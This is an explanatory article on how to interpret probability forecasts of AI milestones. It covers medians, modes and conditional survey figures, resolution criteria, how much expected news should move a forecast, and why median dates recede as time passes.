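# Forecasts of AI milestones: how to read them when news arrives

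## What does a forecast of an AI date state?

Researchers, survey organisations, prediction platforms and AI companies publish forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as writing all of a company's software or outperforming human experts at nearly everything. People usually quote these forecasts as a single year. That year normally comes from a *distribution over dates*, which gives a probability for each date on which the milestone could arrive and some probability that it never arrives.

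The *cumulative probability* is the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date, found by adding up the probabilities from today to that date. It never falls as the date gets later, and it levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never happen. A *percentile* is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches a given level, such as 10% for the 10th percentile. The *median* is the 50th percentile. An *80% interval* runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so the forecaster sees a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it. The *mode* is the single most likely year, and the *mean* is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by probability.

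### One forecast read in full

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. He has a reputation for expecting powerful AI soon, which readers can check against the full probability distributions he publishes. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines one of his milestones as an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

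In early 2026 his distribution for that milestone had its mode in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030. The 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Cut up by American presidential terms, it looks like this (the last two columns are arithmetic on the second):

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability at its end | Chance in the period if it has not arrived before |
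|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% |
| Later, or never | 24% | | |

The mode of a forecast is its single most likely year, and that year can still have a low probability. Kokotajlo's mode is 2028, but he gives a 73% chance that the milestone won't arrive by the end of that year. His 10th percentile falls in 2027, so at least 10 of the other 27 percentage points belong to the time before 2028, which leaves at most 17% for 2028 itself. Most people who hear that "Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year" will wrongly believe that he expects the milestone then.

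The median is a better summary, but it is also a poor guess at the actual year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median more exactly, as December 2030. That means about 22 points of probability accumulate between January 2029 and the end of 2030, or roughly 11% for each year. On his own numbers, Kokotajlo should want odds of about 8 to 1 before betting that the milestone will arrive in 2030. His median means only that he thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive before December 2030 as after it. It doesn't show how much earlier or later he thinks the milestone could arrive, and a forecaster who was sure of the date to within six months could have the same median.

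The interval gives most of the information that the median leaves out, but it is also the least reliable part of the forecast, because nobody has much evidence about the far tail. When Kokotajlo described his views in words in December 2025, he put "say" 9% on things going crazy by the end of 2026 and 6% on there being no AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) even in 2050. An 80% interval that ends after 2050 puts at least 10% on that second outcome. The mismatch may come from the looser word "AGI" or from rounding a guess, and a few percentage points in the tail are enough to move the 90th percentile by decades.

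All of these figures reflect forecasters' views when they were made. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's median forecasts for this milestone about a year and a half earlier.

### Why the mode, median and mean come apart

The mode, median and mean are the same for a symmetrical bell curve. Forecasts of AI dates are lopsided, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late. Most of the probability forms a hump in the near years, with a long thin tail of later dates, a shape statisticians call right skew. The mode is the date at the top of the hump. The median is later, since half the probability has to lie on each side of it. The mean is later still, because a date a century away adds a hundred times as much to the average wait as an equally likely date next year.

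A simple case makes the sizes clear. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the milestone arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose it is the same every year, and that the median is 20 years away. The chance of getting through one year without the milestone, multiplied by itself 20 times, must then equal one half. That chance is 0.966, and the yearly hazard is 3.4%. For the milestone to arrive in exactly the twentieth year, it has to fail to arrive for 19 years and then turn up:

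0.966¹⁹ × 0.034 ≈ 0.018

The milestone has a 1.8% chance of arriving in the median year and a 17% chance of arriving within five years of it. The most likely year is the first, at 3.4%, while the mean wait is about 29 years and the 80% interval runs from 3 years to 66. A forecaster with one consistent view could therefore truthfully answer "next year", "in 20 years" or "in 29 years", depending on whether they were asked for the most likely year, the median or the mean.

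Kokotajlo's hazard rises and then falls. The last column of the table shows it for each presidential term, though the first row covers only about three years. If the milestone hasn't happened by January 2029, 35 of the remaining 72 points fall in the next term, a 49% chance. After four more years without the milestone, the chance for the following term drops to 35%. One would expect this pattern from somebody who sees a strong push towards the milestone in the next few years and would take a long delay as a sign of some obstacle.

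Forecasters rarely quote the mean. A forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no mean unless the forecaster sets that possibility aside, and even then the mean depends on guesses about the distant future. For example, we can estimate a mean from Kokotajlo's table by placing each block of probability at the middle of its period and assuming that the last tenth falls after 2050. If that tenth falls in 2075 on average, the mean is about 2037, and if it falls in 2125 on average, the mean is about 2042. The median is 2030 in both cases.

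Surveys show the same problem. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the responses to a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few respondents gave enormous numbers.

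Skew also spoils subtraction. Given a median for one milestone and a median for a later one, it is tempting to take the difference as the expected gap. Two consecutive waits, each with a constant hazard and a median of 20 years, have a combined median of about 48 years, not 40, since a long delay in either wait is enough to make the total long. Ryan Greenblatt gives a real instance in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). One of his milestones is the point at which an AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median for that is about 3.5 years before his median for AI that beats top experts, yet his median for the time between the two is only around 1.75 years. (Part of the discrepancy comes from a condition he attaches, that the first milestone arrives before 2035.)

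### Medians with an "if" in front

Some forecasts give the probability that an event will happen and then a date that assumes it does, though the date makes a better headline. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 by the panel's own judgement. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

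The survey's 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century. The survey gives that a 0.8 chance, and a 0.5 chance that AGI then comes by 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore wrong as a summary of this survey. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median, the date at which the overall chance reaches 50%, falls somewhere in the late 2050s.

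That "roughly 40%" is also approximate because the product of two medians may not equal the median of the experts' own products. In a panel of three, for example, the first expert might give AGI a 50% chance this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance of coming by 2050. The second gives 80% and 30%, and the third gives 100% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 24% and 90%, with a median of 25%. Working out how far the real panel's median is from the simple product would require the individual answers.

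### A panel is not a person

Kokotajlo and the Institute report different kinds of median. His is the date by which he thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. The Institute's is the middle answer from a group of people, each of whom has their own probability distribution over dates.

A panel's median date does not show how uncertain each forecaster is. If three forecasters all have a median of 2040, the panel's median is 2040 whether each is confident to within a year or has an interval from 2028 to 2100. The spread of answers across a panel doesn't measure individual uncertainty either, because people can agree closely on a median while each is very unsure, or give medians far apart while each is certain.

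The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows a lot of both kinds of spread. Adamczewski combined the answers about automating all tasks and all occupations, and took the median across respondents at each date. This curve reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. But for 2048, a quarter of the respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. On occupations alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. "The median expert thinks" then describes a position between the clusters that few respondents hold. Adamczewski uses the phrase in his suggested summary but concedes that it is a simplification, since nobody in the survey answered a question about 2048 or 2103 directly.

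A group's forecast also depends on how the individual answers are pooled. Averaging the respondents' probabilities at each date, as earlier analyses of the survey did, produces a wider curve than taking the median. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) points out that a panel's number can also change because different people take part, even if nobody changes their mind.

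### What exactly has to happen

A date means little without *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether and when the forecast event has happened. OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", leaves room for dispute. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued against a claim that an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, already met it. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the prediction more precise before anyone could judge it true or false.

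The Institute's rules are much stricter. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists, so the 2050 median is, strictly speaking, a forecast of that vote.

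The Automated Coder is a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for this was mid-2028. The 22-year gap between that date and the 2050 forecast by the Institute's experts doesn't measure how much they disagree, because his forecast covered one occupation at a handful of firms and theirs covered all office work, at a set price. "Transformative AI" is a third target, which in one well-known usage means AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. An AI could pass a test of skill years before it had that impact, or have the impact without passing every test.

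Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The two events are nearly the same, but the published medians were 2047 and 2116. The form of the question also changed the answer when the milestone was the same. Researchers asked for the date with a 50% chance of automating every task gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the probability at 40 years gave a median of 50%. A gap of a decade or two between separate surveys may therefore be due entirely to how the questions were asked, rather than to different beliefs about AI.

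Some forecasters avoid words like AGI and forecast a measurement instead. The most common is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An AI has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds, on average, at half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines it this way for any success rate. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, and the choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. Greenblatt estimated in spring 2026 that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was around 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks.

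A forecast can also depend on an unstated condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed that they did not. Its forecasts since then assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so its median dates now apply to a world without such a slowdown. Someone who agrees with the group on every technical question but thinks a slowdown is likely would expect later dates.

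## Which news does a forecast already expect, and how far should it move the forecast?

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 also expects new models and higher test scores before then, because the milestone would be unlikely to arrive without them. When one of these events happens, it is *expected news*, meaning that she had already given it a high probability. Expected news can still justify changing a forecast, but only by a limited amount, and the limit follows from basic probability theory.

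### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Let H be the claim that the milestone arrives by 2030, and let E be a piece of news that will either come out tomorrow or not. The futures in which H is true fall into two groups, those where the news comes out and those where it doesn't. Adding the groups together gives the law of total probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

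P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. A rational forecaster will give H this probability tomorrow if the news comes out, and P(H | not E) if it doesn't. The right-hand side is therefore the average of her two possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each, and it has to equal her probability today.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named this rule in the forum post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He concluded from it that people can look for evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it, since on average the search will leave them exactly as confident as before. Mathematicians call a quantity a *martingale* if its expected future value equals its present value.

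The rule assumes that tomorrow's probability will be a sensible response to more information. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats a person's future self as an adviser they should defer to, except when that future self has lost information. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues, against standard Bayesian theory, that the rule can fail even for rational people. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view in reply.

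The rule also applies only to the probability of a fixed event, such as the milestone arriving by the end of 2030. A median date can move later just because time passes without the milestone arriving.

### Predictable directions and unpredictable averages

A rational forecaster can often predict which way her next update will go, although people commonly take the rule to mean she can't. The rule requires only that her possible updates, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

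In 2023, when GPT-6 was still a hypothetical model, Carlsmith imagined somebody who was 80% sure that it would be "scary smart". If it was, this person would put the chance of AI doom (an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI) at 50%. If it wasn't, they would put it at 10%. Their overall probability today is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person knows that their number has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. The expected change is zero, because 0.8 × 8 and 0.2 × 32 are both 6.4. Moving to 50% straight away would be a mistake, since it would ignore the one-in-five chance of good news. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* applies the same reasoning to people whose worry about AI rises slowly for years. A long series of small, likely rises is rational if there was always a small chance of a steep fall, even though friends may tell them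 to jump to where the trend is heading.

A forecast can even be more likely to move away from the likelier outcome than toward it. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example in which a woman travelling down a river by boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. She knows that if there isn't, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. She expects to survive, but she is also 80% confident that she will see no sign after a mile and will raise that estimate to 10%.

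The larger a rise in probability would be, the less likely a forecaster should think it is. Carlsmith says that people should give at most a 50% chance to their probability for something ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance to it ever growing tenfold. To see why, take a forecaster who gives H a 10% chance, and suppose that her probability reaches 20% at some point in 60% of possible futures. If 20% is the right number at that point, H comes true in a fifth of those futures, which is 12% of all futures. That contradicts her original 10%. In general, if she has a chance q of reaching x times her present probability p, then H must have a probability of at least q × x × p. This can't be more than p, so q can't be more than 1/x. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should therefore be at least 90% sure that their probability will never reach 50%.

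Expected news can also set a minimum for today's forecast. Carlsmith describes a sceptic who puts the probability of doom below 0.1% and is waiting for conventional academic signals, such as a paper in *Nature*. Suppose the sceptic thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing in the next few years, and would raise the probability of doom above 1% if it did. That possibility alone contributes more than 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%, to the sceptic's probability today. So the sceptic must either raise today's forecast or accept that the paper would be less persuasive.

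### How far one piece of news should move a forecast

Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, and a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. She thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI will complete a week-long software project by itself this year if progress is fast, and a 30% chance if it is slow.

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. Progress is fast in 50 of them, and the news arrives in 45 of those. Progress is slow in the other 50, and the news arrives in 15 of those. The news therefore arrives in 60 futures, so she considers it 60% likely. If it arrives, the chance that progress is fast is 45 out of 60, or 75%. If it doesn't, she is in one of the other 40 futures, of which only 5 are fast, and her probability should drop to 12.5%. The weighted average of the two probabilities is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, which must match her forecast before the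 news.

She expected this news, but it should still move her forecast by 25 percentage points. Staying at 50% because everyone knew it was coming would be a mistake. If the news had not arrived, her forecast should have moved 37.5 points the other way, though the absence of a result rarely makes headlines.

The same change also shifts her forecast of when the milestone will arrive. Suppose it has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if progress is fast, and a 20% chance if progress is slow. Her overall chance starts at 50%, so her median is the end of 2030. The news raises that chance to 65% and makes her median earlier, while its absence lowers the chance to 27.5% and makes her median later.

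Other pieces of news would have different effects on the same forecaster:

| Chance of the news if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Overall chance of the news | "Fast" after the news | "Fast" if it doesn't come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 94.5% | 52% | 9% |
| 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 97% | 41% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
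| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | (can't happen) |

News that a forecaster thought 60% likely can move her probability of fast AI progress by 25 points or not at all, depending on how much more likely the news was if progress is fast than if it is slow. Her probability should stay the same only if the news was equally likely in both cases, which includes news that was certain. News with a 5% chance in both cases, for example, would surprise her but shouldn't change her probability.

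How strongly a forecaster expected the news limits how far it should move her forecast. Her new probability should be no higher than her old probability divided by the chance she gave the news, because the fast futures that contain the news can't outnumber all the fast futures. Starting from 50%, the cap is 83% for news she thought 60% likely, and 56% for news she thought 90% likely. If she claims to have been 90% sure of a new model's test results but moves from 50% to 70% when they come out, then she was less sure than she claims, is reacting to something besides the results, or has overreacted.

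### The steps that a forecast implies

Few forecasters publish probabilities for every step toward a milestone, but readers can work out a minimum for some of them. If a step has to happen before the milestone, it must be at least as likely as the milestone by any given date. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, so he was giving every step that has to happen first at least a 50% chance of happening by then.

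Logic alone doesn't say when each step should come. For that the forecaster needs a path, and the usual one is the growth of METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure at a 50% success rate, after timing people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks. Suppose that the horizon is 16 hours today and doubles every four months:

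| Months from now | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon reaches a working year after seven doublings, or 28 months. A forecaster who bases her date on this path already expects all seven doublings. A headline a year from now that AI can do 128-hour tasks, eight times the present length, would show progress exactly on schedule. If she brought her date forward because of it, she would be counting the same growth twice. A horizon of only 45 hours by then should push her date back, even though it would be almost three times today's.

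In practice she won't be sure of the path. Suppose she thinks the horizon is equally likely to double every four months or every eight. At the slower rate, it would take 56 months to reach a working year. The two paths are close together at first, with horizons of 32 hours and about 23 hours after four months, and measurements are rough. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, a single reading of 32 hours should raise her probability of the faster path only from 50% to 53%. A single reading of 128 hours after a year would raise it to about 75%, and one of 1,024 hours after two years would raise it to 99%. She expected growth on either path, but the later readings help her distinguish between them because the paths have moved further apart.

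The number of doublings needed depends on the success rate that the milestone requires. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at 50% and 80% success as very similar, so a forecast can use the same doubling time for both. But if the 80% horizon were only 2 hours when the 50% horizon was 16 hours, the 80% horizon would need ten doublings, or 40 months, to reach a working year.

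The forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon the Automated Coder needs. Even if two people agree on how fast the trend is going, someone who thinks the Automated Coder needs a horizon of eight working years will expect it a year later than someone who thinks one working year is enough, because the longer horizon takes three more doublings.

### Why expected news moves people by the wrong amount

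Carlsmith's explanation is that people can believe something in the abstract without feeling that it is real. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing that the trenches will be unpleasant and that some of their friends will die, but are still shocked when it happens. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the newest ones in 2023, his gut moved towards seeing powerful AI as the "real deal". That April he saw a paper about 25 artificial agents living in a simulated town, and felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have put a very high probability on seeing such a thing someday.

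This can make a forecaster inconsistent in a way that costs money. Carlsmith returns to the person who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be scary smart, but now this person estimates the danger from a distance and says 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. Somebody offers to buy a ticket from them for $30 that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. At 20% the ticket is worth $20, so they agree. Then they meet the model, their gut takes over, and they go to 50%. They now have to sell for $30 something they value at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on a bet about doom.)

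Gut reactions can also be too weak. Carlsmith notes that a feat people had expected to find frightening can feel mundane when it arrives, because their daily lives haven't changed and they still have the same flat and the same back pain. His essay mostly describes his own experience, so it can't show how common either mistake is.

Experiments give a better idea of the size of the errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) had a computer pick one of two decks at random and showed 500 people a card drawn from it. One deck contained more spades and the other more diamonds, in mirror-image proportions, and participants knew the exact numbers. After seeing the card's suit, they gave the probability that it came from each deck. If 55% of the cards in one deck are spades and the card is a spade, the right answer for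 that deck is 55%. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the sums awkward, and accurate answers improved the odds of a larger bonus.

Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. When the card was very weak evidence, participants treated it as more than twice as strong as it was. When it was very strong evidence, they treated it as about two-thirds as strong as it was. They switched from overreacting to underreacting where the right answer was 64%. Most earlier experiments had used stronger evidence than that, which helps explain why psychologists thought of underreaction as the normal mistake.

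Strength here means the logarithm of the odds, so doubling a weak signal's strength changes its effect very little in percentage points. On the curve Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers, a card that should have moved people to 55% moved them to about 56.5%, and one that should have moved them to 95% moved them only to 88%. Overreacting to one piece of weak news therefore does little harm, but overreacting to many might. Twenty independent pieces of news, each strong enough to move a forecast from 50% to 52%, should together move it to 83%. A forecaster who overreacted to each one as much as the participants did would reach 93%. This may overstate the problem, because participants who saw three cards at once reacted less than they did to one card of the same total strength.

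The researchers' explanation fits AI news well. People can usually tell which direction news should move a forecast but have only a rough idea of how strong the news is, so their guesses about its strength lean towards the middle. For example, a record test score clearly points to earlier dates, but it is much harder to tell whether it should move a median by a week or a year.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning at different points in a game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. An earlier version of the paper by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, first circulated in 2021, also reports that participants who could pay to see cards bought too many that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence.

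Markets are harder to test because nobody knows what the right probability was on a given day. But conservation of expected evidence provides a test that doesn't require knowing it. If beliefs are rational, the average squared change in a probability p must equal the average fall in uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). In the example of the fast and slow worlds, the average squared change is 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.375², or about 0.094. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to an average of 0.156, which is also a drop of about 0.094. An average squared change larger than the average fall in uncertainty suggests overreaction.

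Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to betting on about 260,000 sporting events and to roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. In both, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and the day's news was weak evidence about it. This changed near the end, and in the last two weeks before an option expired, prices moved by the right amount or too little. A forecast of AGI in the 2030s or later resembles the early period, because the outcome is far off and most of the week's news is weak evidence. None of the participants or traders were forecasting AI, though. The card players also became more accurate with practice, so experienced forecasters may do better.

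### Good reasons to move on expected news

When an event a forecaster expected happens, she usually also learns details she didn't expect. "GPT-6 is scary smart" covers many possible models, some much more worrying than others. Carlsmith points out that a forecaster can, without contradiction, expect her probability of doom to average 10% after she meets a scary smart GPT-6, and still have a 5% chance of jumping to 99% and another 5% chance of dropping to nearly zero. The cap on updates applies only to the bare fact that the model is scary smart, not to everything else she learns that day, such as what the model cost or how it fails.

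Other people's reactions can also be evidence, but they are easy to count twice. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who hears one person after another announce that they now believe a claim. Each announcement is a reason to take the claim more seriously. But if the same evidence persuaded all of them, the listener may become more confident than that evidence justifies, and should then lower their confidence.

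A forecaster may also change her mind because she has thought of something new. The law of total probability applies to someone who has already worked out what every piece of evidence would imply, and no real person has. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model did. A large part of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. This change in reasoning would have been justified even if no AI company had published anything that year.

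Sometimes the old number was wrong. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of doom if such systems are built. He soon realised that he would be much more worried than that if he were faced with machines that outstripped humans in science and strategy, and he more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely. He considers whether new evidence justified the change, but he advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number instead of keeping the estimate low for consistency.

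Anyone who has overreacted to a headline can always say that they noticed a new argument. That excuse is harder to use if the forecaster wrote down beforehand what she would believe if the news came and if it didn't.

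## Why does the median date move when nothing unexpected has happened?

When a year passes without the milestone, a forecaster's median date gets later, even though this was usually the outcome she thought most likely for that year. She has only ruled out the dates that have passed, but doing so lowers her probability that the milestone will arrive by any given future date. Someone who sees only the later median may wrongly conclude that she has become more pessimistic about AI progress.

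### One uneventful year

Take the constant-hazard forecast again, with a median 20 years away and a 3.4% chance of arrival each year. If the milestone arrives in the first year, the probability that it arrives by the original median date becomes 100%. If it doesn't, 19 years remain before that date. The chance of getting through all of them without the milestone is 0.966¹⁹, or 51.8%, so the probability of arrival by the original date falls from 50% to 48.2%. The average of the two outcomes is where she started:

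0.034 × 100% + 0.966 × 48.2% ≈ 50%

A forecaster's probability that a milestone will arrive by a fixed date is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value, as conservation of expected evidence requires. This applies only if the date stays fixed. If her median is always 20 years away, her probability of arrival "within the next 20 years" is 50% whenever someone asks, because the phrase refers to a different 20 years each time.

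Her median date is not a martingale. After an uneventful year the hazard is the same as before, so the median is again 20 years away, which is one year later on the calendar. If the milestone arrives during the year, all her probability moves to the day it happened, about 19.5 years before her old median. The average change in years is:

0.966 × 1 − 0.034 × 19.5 ≈ 0.3

She should expect her median to move about 0.3 years later over the year, with a 96.6% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive and the median moves a full year later. The expected change in her mean date is zero. The mean starts 28.9 years away, so an arrival in the first year would bring it forward by about 28.4 years. The 3.4% chance of that offsets the 96.6% chance that the mean moves one year later (0.034 × 28.4 ≈ 0.966 × 1).

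The median should drift later by an average of 8.9 years in total. Once the milestone arrives, the median and the mean both equal the arrival date. The mean doesn't drift on average, so the expected arrival date is today's mean, 28.9 years from now, compared with today's median of 20 years from now.

Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2030 in early 2026, and the rough estimates of his mean were 2037 and 2042. Even if his forecast was perfect, his median should end up 7 to 12 years later on average by the time the milestone arrives. (Those estimates assume that it does arrive.)

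A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of the milestone each year until it arrives, can give a median of 20 years today and again in ten years without contradicting herself. Her first forecast gave a 71% chance that those ten years would pass without the milestone. This defence is much weaker for someone who gives a median of one year for ten years running, because a constant hazard implies only a 1 in 1,024 chance of those ten years passing without it.

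### How fast the median recedes

Let S(t) be the chance that the milestone has not arrived by time t. If it still hasn't arrived at time s, the forecaster removes the dates before s and scales up the rest so that they add to 100%:

P(no arrival by t | no arrival by s) = S(t) / S(s)

The new median, m, is the date at which this ratio is one half, so S(m) = S(s) / 2. With a published forecast, it is easier to use cumulative probabilities. If the forecaster gave the milestone a probability F of arriving by now, and it hasn't, her new median is the date by which she originally gave it a probability of (1 + F) / 2. For example, if she gave it a 20% chance of arriving in the first three years and those years have passed without it, her old 60th percentile becomes her median.

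In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave the milestone a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029. If it hasn't arrived by then, his new median should be his old 64th percentile, halfway between 28 and 100. His cumulative probability for January 2033 was 63%, so the new median would fall in the first half of 2033, more than two years after his original median of December 2030. This shift requires no news except that the milestone hasn't arrived, which he thought 72% likely, and anyone could have calculated the new date in 2026. A newspaper could still report that a leading forecaster had pushed back his date by two years. He will also learn other things by 2029, which could move the median either way.

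The speed at which the median recedes depends on two hazards, the one today and the one at the median date. Over the next short period without an arrival, S(s) shrinks by today's hazard. S(m) has to shrink by the same proportion to remain half of it. If the hazard at the median date is half of today's, that takes twice as long, so the median moves two days later for every day that passes. In general:

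speed of the median = hazard today / hazard at the median date

If the hazard is constant, the median date moves one year later for each year that passes without the milestone, so the remaining wait stays the same. If the hazard is falling, the date moves by more than a year and the wait lengthens. If it is rising, the date moves by less than a year and the wait shortens. The next table compares three forecasts that all start with a median 20 years away.

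| | Falling hazard | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(t), with t in years | 20 / (20 + t) | 0.5^(t/20) | 0.5^((t/20)²) |
| Median wait at the start | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Median wait after 1 year without arrival | 21 years | 20 years | 19 years |
| Median wait after 10 years | 30 years | 20 years | 12.4 years |
| Median wait after 20 years | 40 years | 20 years | 8.3 years |

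The three forecasters started with the same median date. After the same ten uneventful years, their medians are 40, 30 and 22.4 years from the start.

A falling hazard is natural for a forecaster who doesn't know how hard the problem is, because each year without success makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After n failed attempts and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1 / (n + 2) chance of success. If each year since 1956, when the field's founding workshop took place, counts as one attempt at AGI, there were 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a median wait of 65 years, or 2085. A year later there is one more failure and the median wait is 66 years, so the median date has moved two years, to 2087, and it moves another two with each further year without AGI.

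*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, finds severe problems with applying Laplace's rule to AGI in this way. It replaces the rule with a wider family of rules and uses common sense and comparable cases to choose among them. Under these rules, the failure to build AGI so far can also count as evidence, so the starting date still matters.

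A forecaster who extrapolates a trend to a threshold will naturally have a rising hazard. In the earlier example, the time horizon doubled every four months and needed seven more doublings to reach a working year. A forecaster who trusted that trend would see almost no chance of arrival in the first year and a large chance after about 28 months. If the trend stayed on course, her median would hardly move, so the wait would shrink by about a month every month. If her median still moved a month later every month, something other than the passing of time would have to explain it, such as her having raised the threshold.

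Kokotajlo's hazard rises and then falls, so his median should recede slowly in the early years and faster later. If the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2033, the new median would be somewhere after January 2037, based on his early-2026 numbers.

### Many small moves one way and a large one the other

The probability of reaching a milestone by a given date can also move in the same direction for years. Suppose the woman on the river has no warning sign. She thinks there is a 50% chance of a waterfall in the next ten miles, equally likely to be in any of them. After one mile without a waterfall, her probability that there is one in the remaining miles should be 47.4%. After five it should be 33.3%, and after nine it should be 9.1%.

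If the waterfall turns out to be in the tenth mile, her forecast will have moved away from the truth nine times in a row and then jumped to 100%. Each of the nine moves was still correct given what she knew. A rational forecaster may not approach the right answer gradually, and she can't do so if the only possible evidence is the event itself.

The median moves even more strangely on this river. At the start, the cumulative probability of a waterfall reaches 50% at the end of the tenth mile, so her median is ten miles. After one quiet mile, the probability of any waterfall has fallen by less than three percentage points, but it is now below 50%, so her median becomes "never".

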